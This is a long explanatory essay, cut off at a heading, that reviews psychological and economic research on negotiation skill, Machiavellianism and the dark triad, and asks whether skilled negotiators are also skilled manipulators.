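# Are good negotiators good manipulators? The human evidence and what it implies for AI

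## What it would mean for the two skills to coincide

Negotiation is talking with others to reach an agreement that leaves everyone involved better off, whether about a salary, a ceasefire or the price of a used car. Manipulation is steering another person's beliefs or choices by deceit or covert pressure. Many people suspect that whoever is good at one is good at the other. Whether they are right matters for whom a company sends to close a deal, whom two warring parties accept as a mediator and, more recently, what a developer should expect from an AI system trained to bargain well.

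Negotiation and manipulation seem to use the same skill, because a negotiator has to predict how the other side will respond to an offer, just as a con artist has to predict how a victim will respond to a story. But a negotiator also needs the other side to disclose information and to believe what they hear, and a reputation for trickery makes both harder. *Embracing Complexity* (Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer, 2022), a review of research on negotiation, calls it a blend of cooperation and competition. Whether someone expects manipulators to do well or badly at it will depend on whether they think first of the competition or the cooperation.

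### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose a company and a candidate have settled everything about a job except the start date. Starting a month early would be worth $3,000 to the company and would cost the candidate $1,000, in a lost holiday and a hurried move. An early start therefore creates $2,000 of value, however the two sides divide it. If the company pays the candidate $2,000 to start early, each side gains $1,000: $3,000 − $2,000 for the company, and $2,000 − $1,000 for the candidate.

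The *outside option* is what a party gets if there is no agreement. Most of the literature calls it the BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), a term from the handbook *Getting to Yes*. In the example both outside options are worth zero, because without an agreement the candidate starts on the ordinary date for no extra money. The *zone of possible agreement* is the set of deals that both sides prefer to their outside options. Here it runs from a payment of 10 to 30, because the candidate would rather keep the holiday than accept less than 10, and the company would rather wait than pay more than 30.

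*BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) covers common misunderstandings of the outside option. Negotiators who complain of having "no BATNA" still have one, because refusing a deal always leads to some outcome, even if only unemployment or jail. The parties may also keep dealing with each other after a refusal, as when the candidate will work for this company whatever happens about the start date. The outside option can itself be an agreement with somebody else. Suppose the company finds a temporary worker who would cover the month at a net benefit of 12. It will now pay the candidate at most 18, because above that price the temporary worker is the better bargain. The zone shrinks to 10–18, the gain from dealing with the candidate falls from 20 to 8, and an even split means a payment of 14. The company ends up with 16 instead of 10 without anyone there becoming more persuasive.

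This is one reason to be careful about inferring skill from results. Sebenius quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in another bidder early is worth around 50 percent and better bargaining at the end 1 or 2 percent. That is a practitioner's guess, and takeovers differ from job offers, but a negotiator with an excellent record may have succeeded mostly because of good alternatives.

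The other two terms describe what negotiators do inside the zone. *Value creating* means finding terms that increase the total gains, such as by noticing that an early start is worth more to the company than it costs the candidate. *Value claiming* means getting a larger share of those gains. At a payment of 28, the candidate gains 18 and the company gains 2, but the total is still 20. Negotiators have to do both in the same conversation, which creates a conflict. A candidate who truthfully says that an early start would cost 10 helps the company see that a deal is possible, but also reveals that an offer of 11 would be enough.

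Creating value can even produce a zone of possible agreement where there was none. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) gave business students an exercise in which the most the buyer of a gas station can pay is less than the seller needs, so no price alone works. But the seller is about to leave on a sailing trip and will want a job afterwards, and the buyer needs managers. A lower price plus a future job would suit them both, if they discover that option.

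### Willing and able

Much of the research on manipulative people is about personality, and a good part of it concerns the *dark triad*: Machiavellianism (cynicism, self-interest and a willingness to manipulate others), narcissism (a grandiose sense of self and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsivity and a lack of remorse). The three traits overlap, and the terms are not used here as diagnoses. *The Dark Triad and Workplace Behavior* (LeBreton, Shiverdecker and Grimaldi, 2017) treats the traits as matters of degree. It puts the clinical forms at well below 1 percent of the population and the milder forms, by some estimates, at as much as 15 percent. Researchers mostly measure the traits with self-report questionnaires.

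A questionnaire of this kind measures a *disposition*, meaning what a person tends or is willing to do, rather than an *ability*, meaning what a person can do when trying. Researchers do not always keep the two apart. Most of the definitions of Machiavellianism that LeBreton and colleagues collect describe a tendency, a willingness or a belief that manipulation is useful, but one calls Machiavellians "master manipulators", which is a claim about skill. Someone willing to manipulate may not be good at it, and can lie at every opportunity without fooling anyone.

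Work psychologists have long distinguished typical performance, which is roughly what people do on an ordinary day, from maximum performance, which is roughly what they can do at full effort. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting typical and maximum performance with measures of motivation and abilities*, found that tests of ability and tests of motivation formed two distinct factors with a correlation of .44, so they shared about a fifth of their variance. Both factors predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance.

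Something similar appears to hold for manipulation, though the evidence is thinner. Hyde and Grieve (2014), in *Able and willing*, gave 234 people ten questionnaire items about their ability to manipulate other people's emotions, and the same ten items reworded to measure their willingness to do so. The answers separated into two factors. Callous and deceitful people reported more of both, while impulsive and antisocial traits predicted only willingness. However, the ability items measured what people believed about their own ability, and those beliefs may be wrong.

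Some people also have the ability but often don't use it. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a paper on boys with conduct problems, describes work by Drayton and colleagues on adult psychopaths, who could take another person's perspective when they set out to but did not always do so spontaneously. A more ordinary example would be a fraud investigator who knows exactly how a good swindle works but has never attempted one. The investigator has manipulation skill regardless of their score on a Machiavellianism questionnaire.

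### Three claims in one sentence

"Good negotiators are good manipulators" can mean at least three things, and arguments about it often start from one and end at another.

- **The same people have both skills.** This is a correlation between persons. Rank a thousand people by how well they negotiate, rank them again by how well they manipulate, and the two lists will look alike.
- **The same abilities underlie both.** This is shared cognition. The likeliest candidate is *cognitive empathy*, working out what others think and feel without necessarily sharing or caring about it. Psychologists also call it perspective taking or, especially in research on children, theory of mind.
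- **Deceit is part of what makes negotiators succeed.** This is an effect of conduct. The same negotiator in the same situation would do worse without it.

Two skills can be correlated across people without depending on the same ability. If a sales firm teaches its recruits both to trade concessions and to recite misleading scripts, its former employees will be better than average at both because of that training.

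In the reverse case, the two skills share an ability but hardly correlate across people. This is less obvious but probably more important. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, taught three-year-olds about mental states. Children who had been unable to lie began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month. A control group that learned about physical concepts did not change in the same way. So understanding minds helps produce lying. Yet Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of only .23 between the two, or about 5 percent of the variance. Suppose that understanding minds correlated just as strongly with bargaining skill, and that nothing else connected bargaining with lying. The expected correlation between bargaining and lying skill would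 then be .23 × .23, or about .05, and a study would need about 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. A null result from a few hundred participants would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the two skills draw on the same ability.

Whether good manipulators tend to be good negotiators is a separate question from whether deceit improves a deal. A union negotiator may be a superb bluffer at poker but scrupulously truthful at work, where management accepts her figures because they have always checked out. She has both skills, but deceit contributes nothing to her deals. A clumsy seller of used cars may conceal an accident from a buyer who cannot check. The lie raises the price, but it takes no talent, and most people who tried it would get the same result. So deceit can get a negotiator a better deal even if skilled manipulators are no better at negotiating than anyone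 else.

Whether the two skills draw on the same cognition is also a separate question from whether deceit improves a negotiator's results. A recruiter who works out that a candidate would move early for the right sum can use that insight to offer an honest trade. The same insight could have served a deception, but a lie might have spoiled the trade. A candidate can also memorise a sentence about a rival offer that does not exist and say it to every employer. If it works, the candidate has gained from deceit without having to work out what any employer was thinking.

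### What would test each claim

To measure the correlation between persons, researchers would have the same people negotiate and, separately, try to mislead someone, and score both performances. Each person should face several counterparts, because a single result also depends on the counterpart. A Machiavellianism questionnaire can show whether people who are willing to manipulate bargain better, but it cannot replace the test of misleading someone. It misses people who are skilled at manipulation but unwilling to use it, and it includes people who are willing but inept.

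Testing whether negotiation and manipulation rely on the same cognitive ability requires experiments that change that ability and measure the effect on both. The evidence on bargaining is fairly good. Galinsky and colleagues asked some buyers in the gas-station exercise to think about the seller's interests and purposes, and 76 percent of those pairs reached a deal, compared with 39 percent when buyers thought only about their own role. When buyers imagined the seller's feelings, 54 percent reached a deal, which was not reliably different from either group. In another of their experiments, 146 students played recruiters and job candidates with eight issues to settle. Some issues allowed trades, because the bonus mattered more to the candidate and vacation time mattered more to the recruiter. Cognitive empathy helped recruiters both create value and claim it. Those who tried to think as the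 candidate would reached deals worth an average of 12,150 points to the pair, out of a possible 13,200, compared with 10,961 in the control group, and their own share was 6,220 points, compared with 5,515. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings took 5,092 points, and their opponents benefited.

Training studies with children provide evidence for the manipulative half. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, call theory of mind a "double-edged sword". They worked with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had told the truth about a disappointing present. After four weekly sessions discussing what story characters believed and intended, the trained children were more likely than a control group to tell a kind lie about the present, though the difference had faded six months later. Together with the results for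 the three-year-olds, who lied for their own gain, this suggests that theory of mind can support both kind and self-serving lies. A child's fib is still quite different from an adult's manipulation of a counterpart.

One set of experiments on adults comes closer, and it complicates the distinction between ability and disposition. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes work led by Jason Pierce, in which 70 business students recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Students who imagined the tactics a competitor would use became more willing to use unethical tactics themselves, while imagining a cooperator's tactics made no difference. In another experiment, with 233 students, those who had taken a competitor's perspective were also more likely to exaggerate how many anagrams they had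 solved. These results show that perspective taking can make people more willing to deceive when they expect deception from the other side, but not that it makes them better at deceiving. None of the experiments ran the cleanest test of shared cognition, which would be to train one group of adults and then measure both how well they bargain and how well they mislead others.

Measuring the effect of conduct requires another comparison, in which similar negotiators in similar situations are randomly assigned to deceive or not. Observing who lies in ordinary business isn't enough, because if weak negotiators lie more to make up for their weakness, liars will have poor results on average even when each lie helps. But random assignment makes some people lie who would never have chosen to and may be bad at it. The length of the comparison also matters. Boothby and colleagues note that deceivers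 can often gain a significant advantage in the short term, and that discovery can do lasting harm to trust. An experiment that ends when the negotiators reach a deal can measure the advantage but will miss most of the harm.

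## Whether some people are reliably better negotiators

Asking whether good negotiators are good manipulators only makes sense if some people are reliably better at negotiating than others. Someone who gets a good deal one day and a bad one the next, from equivalent positions, may just have been lucky the first time. For decades, most researchers thought that differences between people hardly mattered. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) recount the usual view that personality has little effect on how people negotiate or what they get.

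Much of that view goes back to a 1975 review by Rubin and Brown of experiments from the 1960s and early 1970s, whose results did conflict. For example, Barry and Friedman (1998) report in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* that 9 of 16 experiments found that authoritarian people bargained differently, while 7 did not. But most of the 16 used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player only chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and it's doubtful that this has much to do with haggling over terms. Elfenbein (2021) writes in *Individual differences in negotiation* that many readers took the 1975 review to mean the whole topic was misguided, and that researchers largely abandoned it.

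Even if studies found no traits that predict success, some people could still be reliably better negotiators, because the researchers may have measured the wrong traits. A more direct test is to have the same people negotiate several times with different counterparts and see whether the same ones consistently get better results.

### Dividing a result between two people

In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues studied nearly 150 MBA students in groups of four or five. Each student negotiated once with every other member of the group, in a different exercise each time, such as a merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored how much value each student claimed and created (Harvard Program on Negotiation, *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*).

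To separate the two people's contributions to each score, researchers use a statistical method called the *social relations model*. It treats a score as a sum:

score = average + negotiator effect + counterpart effect + pair effect + chance

Suppose sellers in a group get $500 on average for the same used table. Ana averages $540 across all her buyers, so her negotiator effect is +$40. Sellers who face Ben average $480, so his counterpart effect is −$20. The model predicts $520 when Ana sells to Ben. If she gets $560, the remaining $40 is a pair effect (Ana may be unusually effective against Ben in particular), chance (Ben may have been tired), or some of each.

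In the 2008 study, consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores, a large share for a subject that researchers had nearly given up on. If the whole 46% consisted of negotiator effects, a student's scores in any two negotiations would correlate at about .46, and the averages of two sets of four negotiations would correlate at about .77. It would therefore take several deals to judge someone's skill fairly well. Even if negotiation skill and manipulation skill were exactly the same thing, and researchers measured manipulation perfectly, its correlation with the result of one deal could not exceed about .68 (the square root of .46).

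The 46% is a share of the variation in outcomes between students, so it depends on what else varies. Harvard's Program on Negotiation is too loose when it says that differences among negotiators are responsible for almost half of their outcomes. The simulations assigned each side its position, whereas real job seekers also differ in their outside options, so skill would account for a smaller share of the variation among them. The figure also doesn't show what the better students were doing. A student who cares more than the others about winning will do consistently well, and so might a student who lies in every exercise.

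Because each pair in the study met only once, a pair effect was also hard to distinguish from chance. Separating the two would require the same two people to meet for the first time twice. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, 2018) approximated this with twins. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Twin peeks* (2018), the researchers recruited 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and seated each twin in a separate tent from their sibling. In each tent, two people sold imaginary used furniture to two others for cash prizes of $1 to $20. While Ana bargained with Ben, for example, her twin bargained with Ben's twin in the other tent. If both Ana and her twin did better than their other results would predict, chance was an unlikely explanation.

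The twins performed similarly to each other, which is further evidence that individuals differ. But pair effects explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. Elfenbein commented that "maybe there is no one best negotiator". This does not strictly contradict the earlier study, where individual differences explained 46% of the variation, leaving over half for pair effects and chance together. The twins were also only dividing a fixed sum, whereas the MBA students earned credit for creating value as well. Twins are imperfect stand-ins for each other, but that should weaken the estimates of both individual and pair effects. At least when dividing a fixed sum, how well someone negotiates seems to depend heavily on their counterpart.

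Manipulation is a likely source of pair effects. Elfenbein points out that its success depends on whether the counterpart detects it; an intelligent counterpart might notice inconsistencies, and a well-prepared one might know the true figures. A manipulator could do very well against trusting people and badly against careful ones, so their average results could look ordinary. Studies that report only averages would not show this difference.

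### Satisfaction with the deal

When the twins were asked how they felt about their negotiations, the pattern reversed, and individual differences explained more than twice as much of the variation as pair effects did. Researchers call this kind of outcome *subjective value*. The standard measure is a questionnaire called the Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu introduced in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They asked 103 students, community members and negotiation practitioners what had mattered to them in negotiations, and sorted the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation theorists then grouped the categories, which produced the four dimensions behind the questionnaire: feelings about the terms, oneself, the process and the relationship. Scores on the questionnaire predicted whether negotiators were willing to deal with the same counterpart in future.

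Subjective value can fall as financial results improve. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who concentrated on ambitious targets got better deals but felt worse about them. A negotiator's own satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of skill, and some of its stability may only mean that some people are easily pleased. The counterpart's satisfaction is more useful because it may reveal harm from hard or dishonest bargaining that doesn't show up in the price. Counterparts also respond to more than the terms. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* describes classroom negotiations in which students rated their partners on qualities such as trust, fairness and listening, and said whether they would work with them again. As the title indicates, their preferences differed even where the economic results did not.

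### Which traits predict good results

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, pooled the existing studies and concluded that the old consensus was wrong. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence (skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions) and many personality traits predicted outcomes, measured as a negotiator's own economic gain, the pair's joint gain and the subjective value each side got from the negotiation. Of the Big Five personality traits, extraversion, agreeableness, emotional stability and openness each predicted at least one outcome, but conscientiousness predicted none.

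However, a trait can predict at least one of several outcomes without being generally useful. The meta-analysis also found stronger effects in the field than in the laboratory. Real negotiators have more room to use their skills, but their results also reflect their outside options, which may correlate with traits such as intelligence. The main findings do not include Machiavellianism, and the Big Five has no separate scale for it, so they do not show whether manipulative people bargain better. Early experiments on that question had contradictory results.

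Barry and Friedman's two experiments show more clearly how large the effects are and how much they depend on the task. In the first, 184 pairs of graduate students bargained over the unit price of an industrial commodity, so any gain for one side was an equal loss for the other. The seller could accept no less than $10 and the buyer could pay no more than $35. In the second, 49 pairs negotiated how freely a department store could use or sublet its space in a new shopping mall. This problem had many possible solutions, some much better for both sides than others, and two coders rated the agreements. The table gives the correlations between traits and results. For the second experiment, it uses each pair's combined score on each trait.

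| | Buyer's gain on price | Seller's gain on price | Joint value of lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −.26 | −.11 | .00 |
| Agreeableness | −.07 | −.06 | .03 |
| Conscientiousness | .03 | −.09 | −.10 |
| Cognitive ability | .09 | .02 | .40 |
| Ambition of own target | .57 | .60 | not measured |

Barry and Friedman's correlations of −.07 and −.06 are too small to show that agreeable people generally do badly when haggling over a price, though the study is often remembered that way. Agreeable people did make counteroffers slightly closer to the other side's opening offer, a sign that the opening had influenced their idea of a reasonable price. Agreeableness also reduced sellers' gains when they had set themselves low targets, but made little difference when their targets were high. It made no difference in the lease negotiation. So being unpleasant, or at least unaccommodating, seems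 to help little even when haggling over a price, and an agreeable negotiator can make up for most of the disadvantage by deciding beforehand to aim high.

The correlations for targets are much larger than those for any trait, but they probably overstate the effect because students reported their targets after the negotiation, when they already knew the price. Other evidence also suggests that expectations matter. The program's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, a second Harvard summary of the 2008 study, reports that students with a positive attitude and high expectations tended to perform well. The researchers surveyed many characteristics, including willingness to make false promises. An earlier review by Elfenbein, also called *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, concludes that positive expectations and comfort with negotiating are the strongest and most reliable predictors, and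 also the most open to change. Good negotiators' stable advantage may therefore come partly from confidence that others could acquire.

Barry and Friedman measured cognitive ability by scores on the business-school admissions test. Higher scores did not help either side on price, but they helped pairs find better leases. Oddly, the benefit went to the other party. The developer's ability correlated at .50 with the deal's value to the store and at −.26 with its value to the developer, although the second figure was not reliably different from zero. *Sense and sensibility* reports a similar result for emotional intelligence in negotiations between employees and recruiters. People who were better at recognising emotions reached deals worth more to the pair and to their counterparts. The skill mostly helped the other party, although one might expect people to use it to exploit others. General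 mental ability made no difference in these negotiations, unlike in the lease experiment.

Conscientiousness may have looked irrelevant because the typical exercise leaves little to prepare. Participants get their goals, their limits and the relevant facts on a sheet of paper. Barry and Friedman suspected that this was true of their own price experiment. In *From Preparation to Performance*, Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein (2025) used a complex simulation that required considerable planning. Among 566 participants, conscientious negotiators claimed more value, and people who faced a conscientious counterpart claimed less. In a follow-up with 301 people, conscientious negotiators spent longer planning and gave more weight to the relevant information. In a third study, with 153 people, they again spent longer planning, but effortful planning was highest among the most and least conscientious people,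 so it is not entirely clear how conscientiousness improves results. Still, diligence can apparently win a negotiator a larger share of a deal without deceit.

### Assertiveness and manipulation

People who suspect good negotiators of manipulation may be thinking of mere assertiveness. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) had groups of four negotiate in rotating pairs and coded their behaviour. Negotiators behaved much the same way with each partner and, to a lesser extent, drew similar behaviour from different partners. An earlier working paper, *Who Makes An Effective Negotiator?* (2017), looked for behaviours that were both consistent and effective, and found a common theme that it labels "Asserting the Self". A cluster of narrow personality traits, then chosen to match this theme, predicted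 performance unusually well, while the Big Five did not. That may help explain the decades of weak results, since a broad trait such as extraversion combines assertiveness with sociability, which can be a handicap in haggling.

Assertion and manipulation can both win a larger share. An assertive negotiator states a demand openly and holds to it, while manipulation depends on the counterpart not seeing what is going on. In the start-date example, a candidate who keeps asking for $2,500 to start early has told no lie, but one who invents a rival employer willing to pay $2,500 is manipulating the company. A candidate who says "I can't accept less than $2,500" when $1,000 would do falls between the two. The claim is false, though many negotiators would call it ordinary firmness.

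Elfenbein draws on an older scheme that separates three ways of influencing a counterpart: assertion, manipulation and rational argument. Assertion and manipulation favour claiming value over creating it. Manipulation also makes mutually beneficial trades harder to find, because it gives false information about what each side wants. Researchers cannot use scores for value claimed to distinguish the candidate who keeps asking from the one who invents an employer, since both may leave with $2,500. They have to compare what each candidate said with what that candidate knew.

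## How people high in Machiavellianism do in bargaining experiments

A negotiator's share of a deal doesn't show how they got it, so many researchers have started from personality instead. They give people a questionnaire about manipulation, have them bargain, and check whether the high scorers get a larger share. The psychologist Richard Christie developed the standard questionnaire, the Mach scale. Christie and Florence Geis described the early experiments with it in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970).

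### What the Mach scale measures

In the mid-1950s Christie and two political scientists, Robert Agger and Frank Pinner, tried to work out what a successful manipulator would be like. *Machiavellianism and Power-Dependence Relations in Same and Mixed-Sex Triads* (Benedict, 1972) lists the four characteristics they settled on: little emotional involvement with other people, little concern for conventional morality, no serious mental illness, and little commitment to any ideology. They reasoned that someone who sympathises with others finds it harder to push them into things they don't want to do, and that a person's own needs can distort their view of a situation.

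Christie then took statements from Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *The Discourses*, put them into modern language, and added a few in the same spirit, such as P. T. Barnum's remark that there's a sucker born every minute. In the version called Mach IV, people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The statements include "It is wise to flatter important people" and "There is no excuse for lying to someone else," which is scored in reverse.

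As Benedict points out, these statements measure what a person thinks works, what they think human nature is like, and what they consider right, not how they deal with people. Christie and Geis expected high scorers to be more skilled at manipulation, and they devised their bargaining games to test this.

People also don't like to admit to such views. Among college men, Mach IV scores correlated at about −.35 with a measure of the tendency to give socially desirable answers. Among college women the correlation was about −.75, which suggests that their scores reflected little except how acceptable they thought each answer was. Christie therefore wrote another version, Mach V, which has 20 groups of three statements. In each group, one statement is Machiavellian, another is about as acceptable to say but has nothing to do with Machiavelli, and the third is a buffer at the opposite end of acceptability.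 People choose the statement most like them and the one least like them. If the Machiavellian statement is unflattering, a person who wants to look good will pick the buffer as most like them, but must then choose which of two equally unflattering statements to reject. This makes faking harder, but the reliability of Mach V is only in the .60s, so between 30 and 40 percent of the variation in scores is measurement error.

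### The ten-dollar game

In the best-known of the early experiments, the researchers put ten $1 bills on a table in front of three people. Any two of them could keep the money if they agreed how to divide it, and the third would get nothing. The game ended when two players had made an agreement that the third could not get them to break. In theory, a better offer can break any agreement, so the result depends on persuasion, timing and nerve. For example, if two players agree on $5 each, the third can offer one of them $6 and keep $4, and the player left out can then make a better offer in turn.

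In all seven groups, the player with the highest Mach score was in the winning pair. Two of the three players in each group always win, so a player chosen at random from each group would be in the winning pair all seven times with a probability of (2/3)⁷, or .059. This is just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance.

Christie and Geis got stronger results from a longer exercise, the Con Game. Three players competed for points over a series of games, and did well by forming alliances, bargaining for more than half of the prize, and dropping a partner at the right moment. High scorers won more, especially when the bargaining situation was ambiguous. Benedict cites a correlation of .71 between Mach scores and success in three-person bargaining, whereas the largest correlation between a personality trait and price in Barry and Friedman's haggling experiment was −.26, for extraversion.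 A questionnaire with a reliability of around .65 could not be expected to correlate at more than about .81 with even a perfect measure of skill, and .71 is so close to that limit that it is probably an overestimate.

The Con Game also differs from most negotiations in ways that should favour high scorers. The prize is fixed, so players cannot create value, and the rules allow them to win by betraying a partner. A salesperson would not usually gain by abandoning customers halfway through a deal.

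### When high scorers win

High scorers did not win everywhere, and Christie and Geis looked for a pattern in about 50 experiments on bargaining and persuasion. Hazleton (1977), in *Machiavellianism, Power, and Communication Behavior in the Creative Alternative Game*, sets out the three conditions they identified:

- **Face-to-face contact.** The participants are physically present and can watch and talk to each other.
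- **Room to improvise.** The task is loose enough for participants to decide what to say and when.
- **Distracting emotion.** Participants can become personally involved with people or issues in ways that have no bearing on winning.

The more of these conditions an experiment met, the more often high and low scorers differed.

| Conditions present | Experiments | Experiments in which high and low scorers differed |
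|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 13 |
| Two | 12 | 7 |
| One | 13 | 5 |
| None | 11 | 0 |

Christie and Geis found the three conditions by going through these same experiments, so the table is not an independent test of them. Its count of 13 also covers more than bargaining wins, since an experiment counted if high scorers won more, persuaded others more, resisted persuasion better, or otherwise behaved as predicted. Some later work did fit the theory. Hazleton describes an experiment by Young and Hurt in which high scorers changed their attitudes less than low scorers when they heard a message live, but not when they read it or heard it on tape.

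The condition about emotion also suggests an innocent explanation for part of the advantage. High scorers may win because they concentrate on the money while others get caught up in an argument or in wanting people to like them, and an honest negotiator could do the same.

In Benedict's own experiment, the advantage appeared only in groups that did not hear the game explained aloud. Students at City College in New York played in groups of three, each with one high scorer and two low scorers. In every round the players laid down numbered tiles, and any player or pair with more than half of the total weight won 100 points, which a pair could divide as it liked. A game lasted ten rounds, so an equal share was 333 points. For the first 24 groups, Benedict explained the game aloud before the players read the rules, and high scorers did no better overall. In the four all-male groups among these,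 high scorers averaged 301 points a game and low scorers averaged 349. Benedict then ran eight more all-male groups who got only a closely printed sheet of rules. In those groups, high scorers averaged about 362 points and low scorers about 319.

This seems to support the idea that high scorers thrive on ambiguity. But besides making the rules clearer, the spoken introduction described the game as a test of skill in making and breaking alliances, and urged players to get as good a deal for themselves as they could. Low scorers may have been capable of hard bargaining once they were told that was the point. The men who heard the introduction also bargained for about twice as long. Neither explanation is secure, because Benedict added the printed-sheet groups only after the first result differed from what she expected, and the whole comparison includes only 12 high-scoring men.

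Hardeman (1984), in *The effects of Machiavellianism and locus of control on bargaining behavior*, also studied three-person alliances, with 90 participants. Half scored high in Machiavellianism and tended to think that outside forces control what happens to them. The other half scored low and thought they controlled it themselves. Hardeman found no difference between the groups in whom they preferred as partners, which alliances they formed, or how they divided the money. Because the groups differed in both traits, one trait could in principle have masked the effect of the other. Still, the result fits poorly with a correlation of .71.

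### Low scorers who manipulate

The most successful player in Benedict's 24 original groups was a man with a low Mach score. He pleaded, cajoled, threatened and confused the other two players, took all 100 points in four of his alliances, and finished one game with 690 points out of 1,000. Two men with high Mach scores who won the $5 first prize each gave $2 of it to the player who came last, so that everyone in the group went home with $3. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate how much behaviour Mach scores don't predict.

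*On the Manipulative Behavior of Low Machiavellians* (Shepperd and Socherman, 1997) provides more systematic evidence. Shepperd and Socherman acknowledge that high scorers have generally used more manipulative tactics, and a greater variety of them, in experiments that condoned manipulation. But they suspected that high scorers are too domineering to use tactics that require looking weak, such as sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose so that an opponent will relax. In an experiment with 66 people, low scorers sandbagged when they were competing and unsure that they could win otherwise. High scorers tried to look strong even when sandbagging might have helped them. The equivalent in a negotiation might be a buyer who pretends to be inexperienced so that the seller will reveal too much. If Shepperd and Socherman are right, the people who do this best may have unremarkable Mach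 scores.

### Taking the money in one-shot games

Economists have used the Mach scale with much simpler games. In a typical trust game, one player can send money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. If $10 grows to $30, the second player can return $15, leaving both better off, or keep everything. Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, found that high scorers were less likely to repay the first player's trust. Dahling and colleagues (2009), who developed a newer Machiavellianism scale, summarise the research on economic behaviour as showing that high scorers try to maximise their own profits with little regard for their partners.

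Keeping the $30 takes no skill, so the result shows only that the scale predicts willingness to exploit someone. We can't infer from it whether high scorers could have persuaded a reluctant partner to send the $10.

High scorers seem to respond to incentives. *Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomäki and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which high scorers behaved more selfishly than others when they had no punishment to fear. It also describes work by Meyer on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. High scorers accepted unfair offers more often when the game was played once, which is the profitable choice because $2 out of $10 is better than nothing. In the repeated version, where giving in can invite more low offers, they resisted exploitation.

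Psychopathy appears to work differently in the same game. *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* describes a study by Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman of 47 prisoners. Those high in primary psychopathy, the callous and unemotional kind, were less likely to accept unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money. They also offered less when they could divide a sum however they liked. Secondary psychopathy, which is more a matter of impulsiveness, showed no such pattern. Callous people evidently do not always make the choice that earns them the most money, though prisoners are hard to compare with students.

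PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* reports a study by Gervais and colleagues in which people with more primary psychopathic traits tended to defect selectively, on partners who were of little value to them. Their partners were no more likely to defect in return or to predict the defection, so they apparently failed to spot the risk, at least during the short experiment.

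### Haggling over a price

Real negotiation gives people more scope to charm or mislead each other than these games do. *The dark side of negotiation* (Woodworth, Black and colleagues, 2016) tests Christie and Geis's condition about face-to-face contact most directly. The researchers randomly assigned 206 Canadian students to bargain in pairs over two concert tickets, either in person or by live computer chat. The negotiation was purely competitive, and each pair had 20 minutes. Participants also filled in questionnaires on all three dark-triad traits.

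People with high dark-triad scores negotiated more successfully in person than online. Online, they were 12.5 percent less successful than people with low scores, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Manipulators less convincing online than in person, UBC research shows* (2016). The announcement advises anyone who must do business with a narcissist or psychopath to do it online, suggesting that such people are easier to "smoke out" there.

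The experiment measured who got the better price, so it does not quite show that people detect high scorers' personalities online. High scorers may do badly in a chat window because they rely on a confident manner, which doesn't come across in typed messages. An assertive but honest negotiator would lose the same advantage. High scorers did better in person than online, but this does not mean that they beat low scorers by a similar margin in person. And because the headline result combines three traits, it can't show that Machiavellianism in particular was responsible. *The influence of the Dark Triad and communication medium on deceptive outcomes* (Crossley, 2016), a follow-up on deception, found an online disadvantage only among the people who scored highest on psychopathy and narcissism.

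### Deals with several issues

When a negotiation covers more than one issue, pushing for a larger share can make it harder to find good trades. Early studies of Machiavellianism had mixed results on the net effect. Fry (1985), who studied bargaining with room for joint gains, found that high scorers got better outcomes than low scorers, while Greenhalgh and Neslin (1983) did not.

A later experiment separated the two parts of the result. The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and "Dark" Personality Traits* describes how Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2015) paired undergraduate business students to negotiate the simulated sale of a family business, in which they could both claim and create value. The students completed dark-triad questionnaires two months later as part of a class assignment, so the negotiation is less likely to have affected their answers.

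Students who scored high on Machiavellianism or narcissism did not claim more value than others. Those who scored high on psychopathy did, but they were significantly worse at creating value, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Suppose, for example, that two ordinary negotiators find a deal worth 24 and split it evenly, for 12 each. A more psychopathic negotiator takes 60 percent but finds a deal worth only 20, and so also gets 12. The counterpart gets 8 and bears the whole loss, which an employer would miss if it looked only at its own negotiators' results.

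Pairs in which both students scored high on psychopathy reached slightly worse joint outcomes, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

This is the best evidence on whether people with dark traits are good at negotiating overall, and it suggests that they are about average. It does not show how the students high in psychopathy claimed more. They may have lied about what the business was worth to them, or just refused to make concessions.

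### Narcissism

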